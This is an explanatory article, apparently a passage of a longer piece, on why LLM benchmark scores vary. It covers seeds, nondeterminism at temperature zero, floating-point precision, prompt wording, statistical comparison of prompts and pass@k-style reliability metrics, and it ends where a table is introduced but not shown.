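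Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 4.8 points to 1.5, because the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 0.3 points, although they estimated it from three runs.

An evaluator can also work out how close someone else's result should be. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting a prediction interval, the range in which a future average should fall:

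`mean ± t × s × sqrt(1/n + 1/n')`

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs already done, n' is the number of runs in the future test, and t is a constant that depends on n. For ten runs and a 95% interval, t is 2.26. If another team also averaged ten runs of the DeepSeek model, its result should be within 4.9 points of 28.7%. If it ran the test only once, its score could range from 17% to 40% through random variation alone.

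Blackwell and colleagues tried this on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760. On the larger set, five of the six models needed at most four runs at default settings to narrow the interval to less than one point. The smaller set took more runs.

If everything else is identical, fixing the seed makes the software repeat the same random draws and produce the same score. This does not remove the uncertainty, because a different seed might have given a much better or worse score.

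### Why replies differ at temperature zero

Identical runs can produce different scores even at temperature zero, where there are no random draws for the seed to affect. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Over ten runs at temperature zero, the best and worst scores on some tasks differed by up to 15 points. When GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, it gave the same final answer in all ten runs on only half of them, and there was no question on which all ten replies were worded identically.

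Most of these models ran on servers the researchers did not control, so they could only guess at the cause. One clue was that Llama-3-8B gave identical replies every time when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual techniques for speeding it up.

#### Rounding depends on the order of addition

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains these differences in detail, starting with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of each addition. Rounding at different points can change the total.

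Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware uses binary digits, but rounding can still make the total depend on the order of addition. In one of the article's examples, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

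#### Other users' requests change the order

A language model calculates each logit through a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms. The sums run on a graphics processor, or GPU, which has many cores working at once. To use the cores efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch.

When the batch is large, each core can do whole sums by itself, adding the terms in a fixed order. When the batch is small, there may not be enough sums to keep all the cores busy, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial totals, like adding the two 4s separately in the example. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how many other people are using the server.

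*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this, describing a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, with many cores working in parallel, and got exactly the same result every time. In normal use, a model's calculations contain almost no steps whose result depends on which core finishes first. The server would give the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control what others send.

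#### One token changes the rest of the reply

These differences are usually far too small to affect the choice of token, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two replies to the same question were identical up to a certain word. In one run, the model then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

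Once one word differs, the two runs are continuing different texts, so the change can lead to a different sentence, then a different method, and sometimes a different answer. Longer replies have more chances to diverge. If one token in 1,000 were close enough to a tie to flip, a reply of ten tokens would stay the same 99% of the time, but a reply of 1,000 tokens would stay the same only 37% of the time. Atil and colleagues found that longer replies were less consistent in their data.

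Thinking Machines measured the overall effect by sending the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. There were 80 distinct replies among the 1,000, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

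Both birthplaces are correct, so this split would not affect a benchmark score. The experiment measured changes in wording, which are much more common than changes in accuracy.

### Which tokens are affected

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities to catch variation too small to change a word of the text. They ran ten MMLU questions alongside other questions in batches of 2 to 16, repeated each test 50 times, and recorded how much the probabilities varied. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU.

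The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. The difference comes from the softmax formula. When only two tokens are possible, a small change Δz in one logit changes that token's probability p by approximately:

`Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × Δz`

If Δz is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises by about 2.5 points, while a probability of 0.99 rises by only 0.1.

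With greedy decoding, a shift can change the output only in a much narrower part of this range. A token whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78 is still the most probable, so the output doesn't change. With sampling, any shift can change which token the software draws, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect on generated text is probably not negligible. But a shift of two percentage points changes the draw only about one time in 50, so it should usually matter much less than the random draw itself.

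The variation was similar in size across models, including four versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This suggests that some models give more stable answers because they write less or have fewer near-ties, not because their calculations are more precise. An evaluator might therefore be able to estimate a model's stability from the token probabilities in a single run.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Their set-ups differed, and Yuan and colleagues compared results across different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, so an evaluator can't assume that either large or small batches give more consistent results.

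### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they always add numbers in the same order. For example, when the software divides a sum of 1,000 terms between cores, it normally chooses the number of pieces according to how busy the GPU is. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, giving three of 256 terms and one of 232 however many other requests there are. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

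Batch-invariant software is slower. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the standard software produced 1,000 replies in 26 seconds, while the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The method also doesn't guarantee the same output on a different type of GPU or after a software update, so two laboratories could each get repeatable results that differ from the other's.

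Another option is to make the rounding errors smaller by using a more precise number format. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 1.00012 as 1.0. FP16 also uses 16 bits but is more precise, and the 32-bit format FP32 is much more precise than either. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's AIME'24 score across the 12 set-ups, in points.

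| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two models, which reason at length before they answer, varied much more than the others. With BF16, the typical reply length for each had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across the set-ups.

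The figure of 9.15 points is a rough estimate from 12 runs, but it is well above the standard deviation of 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues found when they sampled the same model's answers with different seeds. Choosing temperature zero therefore did not make this model's score more reliable when the hardware could change. Anyone who ran the test once on one machine would not have seen this uncertainty.

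The number of questions also affects how much scores vary. On MATH500's 500 questions, more than 90% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's replies diverged between set-ups in BF16, but its score had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. In FP32, 2.2% of the replies diverged.

FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues developed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. A newer method in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches. It reduces the differences between number formats but doesn't guarantee identical output.

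Yuan and colleagues also argue that low precision makes sampled scores less stable, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they averaged 16 sampled runs of the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME'24 in BF16, the average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. Ordinary sampling could explain almost all of this variation. If single runs had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, as in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the average of 16 runs would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points even without rounding errors.

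### When the temperature cannot be set

Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs for evaluators who have the resources for them, and FP32 for those who use a single greedy run. People who test commercial models through the developer's servers usually can't choose the number format, and with some reasoning models they can't choose the temperature either. Some Claude models ignore the temperature setting, and Cui and Alexander (2026) found in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* that GPT-5-mini runs only at its default temperature of 1 and that GPT-5.2 accepts a different value only with reasoning turned off. With such models, evaluators can learn how much the score varies only by repeating the test.

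Cui and Alexander also showed how much repeated runs can differ on a longer task. They asked six commercial models to write code that would analyse 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The code had to identify people who had been reappointed, calculate each department's reappointment rate, and test whether the rate depended on the number of appointments. They ran every combination of model, prompt and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

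Runs with identical settings sometimes gave different results, even at temperature zero. Across the experiment, the estimated relationship varied in size and sign. Most runs showed no statistically significant relationship, which agreed with a human analysis, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

Much of the variation came from how the code prepared the data, such as how it handled missing values or which of two records it put first. The instructions left these choices open. When several choices are reasonable, a small random difference can determine which one is made, and the rest of the analysis follows from it.

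### Variation by hour and weekday

Calculations of sampling noise assume that repeated queries are independent draws from the same distribution, so the model's chance of answering correctly stays the same from one query to the next. On a commercial server, that chance might change with the time of day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found that requests were lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and peaked between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. A provider under heavy load might save computing power in ways that make answers worse, such as sending some requests to a compressed version of the model.

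Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether GPT-4o's performance follows a daily or weekly pattern. They asked a fixed version of the model, at temperature 1, the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 replies, each scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.63, with no upward or downward trend over the three months.

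The researchers averaged each group of ten replies and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular cycles. They found six significant cycles, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, and attributed about 20% of the variance in the averages to them. Together, the cycles could move the score by about 0.14 from peak to trough, or 14% of the full scale. None of the cycles was exactly 24 hours long, and the researchers suggest this is because the daily pattern differs between weekdays and weekends. Such a pattern should produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours, and they found cycles of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

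If performance changes over time, collecting more replies does not always make the average more accurate. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly averages 70% over a week but varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluator who collects 1,000 replies in one hour will measure that hour's performance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. But performance in that hour could easily be 5 points above or below the weekly average, and collecting another 10,000 replies in the same hour would not correct this. An error bar that assumes independent draws would be much too narrow for the weekly average.

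However, Tschisgale and Wulff's figures don't clearly show that such cycles exist. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent replies would have a variance of about 0.0068 even if time made no difference. The variance implied by the paper's figures is about 0.0069, whereas real cycles of the reported size should have raised it to about 0.0080. The researchers also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, apparently without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce four or five significant frequencies, close to the six they found.

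*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a physics analysis over five days that included a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the server, but the quality of its results stayed fairly stable. *GardenBench* (2026) tested current models every day for two weeks in August 2026. Every model's accuracy fluctuated slightly, with the largest swings in DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but none rose or fell consistently. Sampling also causes daily fluctuations, so these don't show that server load affects accuracy.

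There is better evidence that the service hosting a model can affect its score. Blackwell and colleagues ran their 100 compass questions 90 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's servers and 90 times through OpenAI's, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The model had the same name and version number on both services.

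Researchers could test whether server load causes daily cycles by running the same open-weight model on a shared server and on a private machine at the same times. Cycles caused by load should appear only on the shared server. Until someone runs this test, Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to spread queries evenly over at least a full week is a sensible precaution for studies of hosted models, and it need not require more queries.

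## Separating the effect of wording from chance

When one prompt scores two points higher than another, it may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared system prompts describing a scientific profession with a baseline prompt, using 300 questions from SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions. It ran the comparison three times. On the 280 questions with complete data, the profession prompts scored 1.8 points higher than the baseline in the first run, the same in the second and 0.4 points higher in the third. A team that stopped after the first run could have reported a small improvement.

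Gaps like this are normal when two prompts work equally well. Model B's GPQA Diamond score, from the previous section, has a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.6 × √2, or 2.3 points. One of two equally good prompts will appear to beat the other by at least that much about one time in three.

More runs separate a prompt's effect from chance, but they don't show whether a different wording of the same idea would have the same effect. Suppose 50 runs show that "You are a leading astronomer" raises a score by two points. That is good evidence that this sentence helps, but not that expert roles do, because "Answer as an astronomer would" might have had no effect. In Kong and colleagues' role-play experiment, adding one cheerful sentence to the teacher's reply raised the score by 2.4 points, more than many of the effects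 that people attribute to roles.

### A design that can tell them apart

To test whether a technique works, an evaluator can write several prompts that use it and several that don't, then run each prompt several times on the same questions. With 200 questions, five prompts of each kind and three runs, this takes 6,000 replies.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends three runs as a workable minimum but warns that three may still give an unstable estimate of the variance. It advises choosing in advance the smallest difference that would change a decision, then using a small pilot to work out how many questions and runs are needed to detect it. If the budget can't cover that many, the evaluator should narrow the claim or give no verdict.

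#### Comparing question by question

Using the same questions for every prompt allows a paired comparison, in which the evaluator subtracts one prompt's mark from the other's on each question before averaging. If A and B are the marks under the two prompts, the variance of the difference is:

`Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)`

A question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other, so the two prompts' scores have positive covariance, and their difference varies less than it would with two separate sets of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that when two models each score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 tasks, an unpaired difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Two prompts for the same model should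 have at least as much in common as two models, so pairing should also help when comparing prompts.

When each prompt is run once, all the evidence for a difference between them comes from discordant pairs, the questions that only one of the two prompts got right. Suppose a new prompt gains eight questions on GPQA Diamond, or 4 points. If it got 10 questions right that the old prompt missed, and missed 2 that the old prompt got right, tossing a fair coin for each of those 12 questions would give a split at least that uneven only 4% of the time. If the counts were 20 and 12, the gain would still be eight questions, but coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. Someone who sees only the two total scores can't distinguish these cases.

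A single run of each prompt can sometimes rule out chance as the explanation for a difference in scores, but only for the two exact prompts tested. The results must also be properly paired. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that two results with the same task name are not a pair if the inputs or the state of the software differed.

A model that knows the answer to a question will tend to get every wording of it right, so five versions of 200 questions provide less information than 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the versions of each one together, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

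The same paper includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model, so there is no true difference to detect. Someone evaluating prompts can do the same by running one prompt under two labels. If the analysis often shows a significant difference between the two runs, its error bars are too narrow.

#### Allowing for the number of prompts tried

The more prompts an evaluator tries, the luckier the best one is likely to be. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the expected inflation from reporting the best of K attempts:

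`inflation = E[max(Z_1, ..., Z_K)] × SD`

Each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and SD is the standard deviation of the noise in one attempt. For ten attempts, the first factor is about 1.54, so if Model B ran once with each of ten equally good prompts, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons is enough when the evaluator has fixed the list of comparisons in advance. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) made six comparisons between prompts for agents that tune neural networks, with ten matched runs for each. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between matched runs by size and tests whether one prompt tends to do better than the other. They then applied the Holm correction, which for six tests requires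 the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. All six differences remained significant after the correction.

At least eight matched runs were needed for any of the six comparisons to remain significant after the correction. Even if one prompt scores higher in every run, the exact version of this test can't give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ for n matched runs, which is 0.0625 for five runs, 0.016 for seven and 0.002 for ten.

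Automatic prompt search is harder to correct, because the software may try hundreds of prompts and use the results to write new ones. The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of skipping this step, using 11 open-weight models and the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best score from a shortlist of prompts was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

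Some of that gap is not inflation, because the reference value is a nearly equally weighted average over the whole shortlist, and the best prompt may really be better than the average one. In a stricter comparison from the same results, the researchers chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. It averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points less than the best score on the full set, so luck in choosing the winner probably added less than a point here.

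Developers can benefit from this kind of luck without intending to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most models' published scores were above the median score across the prompts it tried. This pattern would appear if developers kept whichever prompt worked best during development, but also if their prompts really suited their models.

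### Rewording compared with resampling

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. They wrote each question in seven ways and ran each wording five times per model at temperature 0.7, so each model gave 35 answers per question.

The researchers measured how often one of two answers to a question was right and the other wrong. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, this happened significantly more often when the question was worded differently for each answer than when the wording was the same. On TruthfulQA, for example, it happened with Qwen3-8B 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right under any wording.

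The count of 11 out of 12 is less impressive than it sounds, because two answers to different wordings are also two separate random draws. Suppose a model has a probability p₁ of answering correctly under one wording and p₂ under another. A little algebra gives the expected difference between the two rates of disagreement:

`different wordings − same wording = (p₁ − p₂)²`

A square can't be negative, so rewording always causes at least as much disagreement as resampling, apart from measurement error. The count therefore shows that wording had a detectable effect in 11 settings, not that it had a larger effect than chance.

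For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the gap is 10.6 percentage points. The square root of 0.106 is about 0.33, so changing the wording of a question typically changed the model's chance of getting it right by about 33 percentage points, although the effect was probably much larger for some questions and absent for others. By the same calculation, wording caused about three-fifths of the variation in the model's marks on a given question, and chance caused the rest.

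Paraphrases that changed the meaning are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because human annotators disagreed with the study's check for equivalent meaning on only 2% of the TruthfulQA pairs they examined.

The pattern was similar with greedy decoding, where different wordings produced different marks up to 16.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 4.9% for repeated runs. Rerunning 6,596 wordings of GSM8K questions under identical settings changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of the marks, depending on the model, about equally often in each direction.

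### Prompt, model and chance in creative tasks

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues split the variance in a task with no correct answer by source. They asked 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, for uses for a plastic bottle. Each model replied 100 times to each of ten prompts, at its default settings. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. The table shows each source's share of the variance.

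| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The choice of prompt affected originality nearly as much as the choice of model did, but the ten prompts differed in more than wording. One gave the model a creative persona, one warned it against generic ideas, and another suggested ways of thinking across different fields. Only four made minor changes, such as a paraphrase or spelling mistakes. The 36.4% therefore mostly reflects differences between prompting strategies and is weak evidence about the effect of phrasing alone.

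The share of variance due to chance also depends on what the researchers scored. Replies contained about 48 ideas on average, and each reply's originality score was the mean of its ideas' ratings, so much of the randomness had already averaged out. The number of ideas is a single count per reply, and chance accounted for a third of its variance. With only one reply per model and prompt, Haase and colleagues could not have distinguished that third from real differences in how each model responds to each prompt.

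### Total evaluation error

Messing's total evaluation error framework helps evaluators decide how many questions, wordings and runs to use. It borrows from survey research, where statisticians treat every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. An evaluator first runs a small pilot that combines different questions, wordings, temperatures and models, including any models used as judges. The evaluator then fits a statistical model to estimate how much variance each source contributes, and puts those estimates into a formula to predict the error of a larger test before running it.

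For one model at one temperature, with no judge, the formula reduces to:

`Var = s_item/N + s_prompt/V + s_item-prompt/(N × V) + s_run/(N × V × R)`

Here N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and R the number of runs of each wording. Each s is a variance. The item variance arises because some items are harder than others, and the prompt variance because some wordings raise or lower the whole score. The item-prompt variance arises because some wordings help on some items and hurt on others, and the run variance comes from chance.

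Suppose the item variance is 0.15, the prompt variance 0.0004, and the item-prompt and run variances 0.03 each. These numbers are illustrative, but they would suit a model that scores about 70%. A prompt variance of 0.0004 means that scores under different wordings have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 200 items, one wording and one run, the variance of the measured score is 0.00075 + 0.0004 + 0.00015 + 0.00015, or 0.00145, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points. The table compares this with the standard errors from three ways of using five times as many replies.

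| Items | Wordings | Runs of each | Replies | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Repeating the same wording barely helps, because it reduces only the last term. Adding new questions helps most, if the evaluator can get them, but with a single wording the standard error cannot fall below 2 points, however many questions are used.

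Using several wordings is even more useful when comparing two prompting techniques on the same items. The item term cancels, but each technique contributes its own prompt, item-prompt and run terms. With the same illustrative variances and 200 items, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points for one wording and one run of each technique. Five runs of the same wording reduce it to 3.4 points, while five wordings with one run each reduce it to 1.7.

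Ordinary error bars leave out the prompt term, so they become more misleading as a benchmark grows. In this example, with 2,000 items and one wording, the usual calculation would give a standard error of 1.0 point, but the true figure is 2.2. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. With one judge model, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, intervals meant to contain the target value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time.

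Leaving a source of variation out of the error bars can change how a leaderboard should be read. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, and its published error bars reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those error bars don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's system prompt and tools, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

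#### The result for MMLU

Messing applied the framework to 200 MMLU questions with four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences between questions accounted for 79.9% of the variance of the average score. Another 10.5% came from differences between models in which questions were hard, and 6.7% from differences between the models' overall scores. All terms involving the prompt totaled 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

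A simulation then compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls. The design guided by the framework added wordings only after using every available question. Asking each question three times with one wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that design's. When many calls were available, the framework-guided design had about half the error of one that also used every question but kept to a single wording.

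### Why estimates of the prompt's share differ

For most open-weight models, Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance to the prompt, nearly 20 times Messing's 2.7%. The two figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals.

The Brittlebench figure is for single answers, each marked 0 or 1. Messing's is for an average over four wordings, which divides every prompt term by four but doesn't reduce the variance from differences between questions. With only one wording, the same components would make the prompt's share about 10%. The two measures can give different results for the same model. With the illustrative variances above, a study that couldn't separate wording from chance would attribute 29% of the variance in single answers to the prompt, while the prompt terms would make up 15% of the variance in an average over 200 items, four wordings and eight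 runs.

Brittlebench calculates its prompt share from single runs, so the share includes sampling noise. Messing uses eight runs, which makes it possible to estimate that noise separately. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, chance would have made up about two-fifths of a prompt share calculated from single runs.

The prompt changes also differed. Brittlebench includes typos in half the words and quotation marks around the whole prompt. Messing allows only wordings that keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A fifth wording failed this test because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%.

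The 2.7% therefore describes only four carefully matched wordings and does not show that prompts hardly matter on MMLU. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced MMLU and three science benchmarks and found that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, with opposite effects on different types of task. Messing's small share is more relevant to an evaluator who averages over sensible wordings. Someone who will ask a question once, perhaps with a few typos, has more reason to worry about the variation that Brittlebench measures.

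### What NIST recommends

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that it could have included. The item term in the formula above belongs only in the error bar for generalised accuracy, because benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of questions.

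The report recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy, choose a matching method, and disclose the assumptions behind it. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, explains that the choice matters because the usual error bar, based on the spread of marks across questions, is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy. Running more trials of each question can make this error bar narrower. Two models may also differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

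Keller and colleagues also argue for generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical method that can estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. They tested the method on results from 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and a multilingual version of MMLU. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

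The method also separates variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. NIST reports that the models' answers to individual questions were more consistent on the table task, which the average scores did not show. But this separation does not isolate the effect of wording. An evaluator who follows the advice with only one prompt will still get an interval that is too narrow for claims about how the model would perform with other prompts.

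## What best-case, average and every-time scores measure

Someone who says a model can answer the planet question might mean that it answers correctly with at least one prompt, most of the time, or every time. A normal benchmark score is an average, so it can't show which is true of a particular question.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives each agent three attempts at every task and reports three scores. The share of tasks solved at least once measures capability, the average success rate measures expected performance, and the share solved all three times measures reliability. For many models, the reliability score is a third to a half of the capability score.

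### Repeated attempts at the same task

The usual name for the best-case score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. The every-time score is pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt at a task, then:

`pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k`

`pass^k = mean of p^k`

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over all the tasks. Programmers can use pass@k because they can run tests to find the one working program among several failures. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to treat every customer correctly.

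Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both scores from n attempts with c successes. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

`pass@k = mean of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

`pass^k = mean of C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at a task, and k is 2. The five attempts form ten pairs. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate for pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 30%. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 36% for pass^2, but this shortcut is too high on average because random error in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

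In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20 of any model tested, but Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success and second on pass^20.

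The pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used the shortcut of raising each task's success rate to the 20th power. GPT-5.2 completed 44 tasks, or 8.7%, in all 20 attempts, but the shortcut gives 11.8% because a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of a task completed every time.

### Repeated attempts in different words

These scores normally come from sending the same prompt again, but users word their requests differently. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility, A, as the probability that a model answers it correctly under a randomly chosen wording that keeps its meaning. They estimate it as the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. Two further scores then correspond to pass@k and pass^k:

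`Access@k = mean of 1 − (1 − A)^k`

`Reliable@k = mean of A^k`

Suppose Model X has an accessibility of 0.5 on every question, while Model Y always answers the same half of the questions correctly and never the other half. The table shows their scores for one, two and five wordings.

| Wordings | X, at least one right | X, all right | Y, at least one right | Y, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
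| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 50% | 50% |

Models X and Y both average 50%. A programmer who can test each answer would prefer X, which answers nearly every question correctly within five attempts. A company that sends answers straight to customers might prefer Y, as long as it can identify which half of the questions Y gets right.

Access@k and pass@k can differ for the same model. Faghih and colleagues found that using five wordings of a prompt instead of five samples of one wording raised the at-least-once score by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the every-time score by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Someone who only resends one prompt will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do and overestimate how reliably it does it for people who word their requests differently.

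### The main accessibility study

Faghih and colleagues measured accessibility on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MATH500, MMLU and BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly. On each benchmark, they tested 18 to 21 models with reasoning off, from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini. They used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the questions in different structures and tones, removed near-duplicates, and used other models to reject rewrites that changed the meaning. They kept only questions with at least five valid wordings, and most had seven or more.

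The table shows the median across models for each benchmark. The last column is the share of questions that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others. The researchers took each median separately, so the last column doesn't exactly equal the best-case score minus the every-time score.

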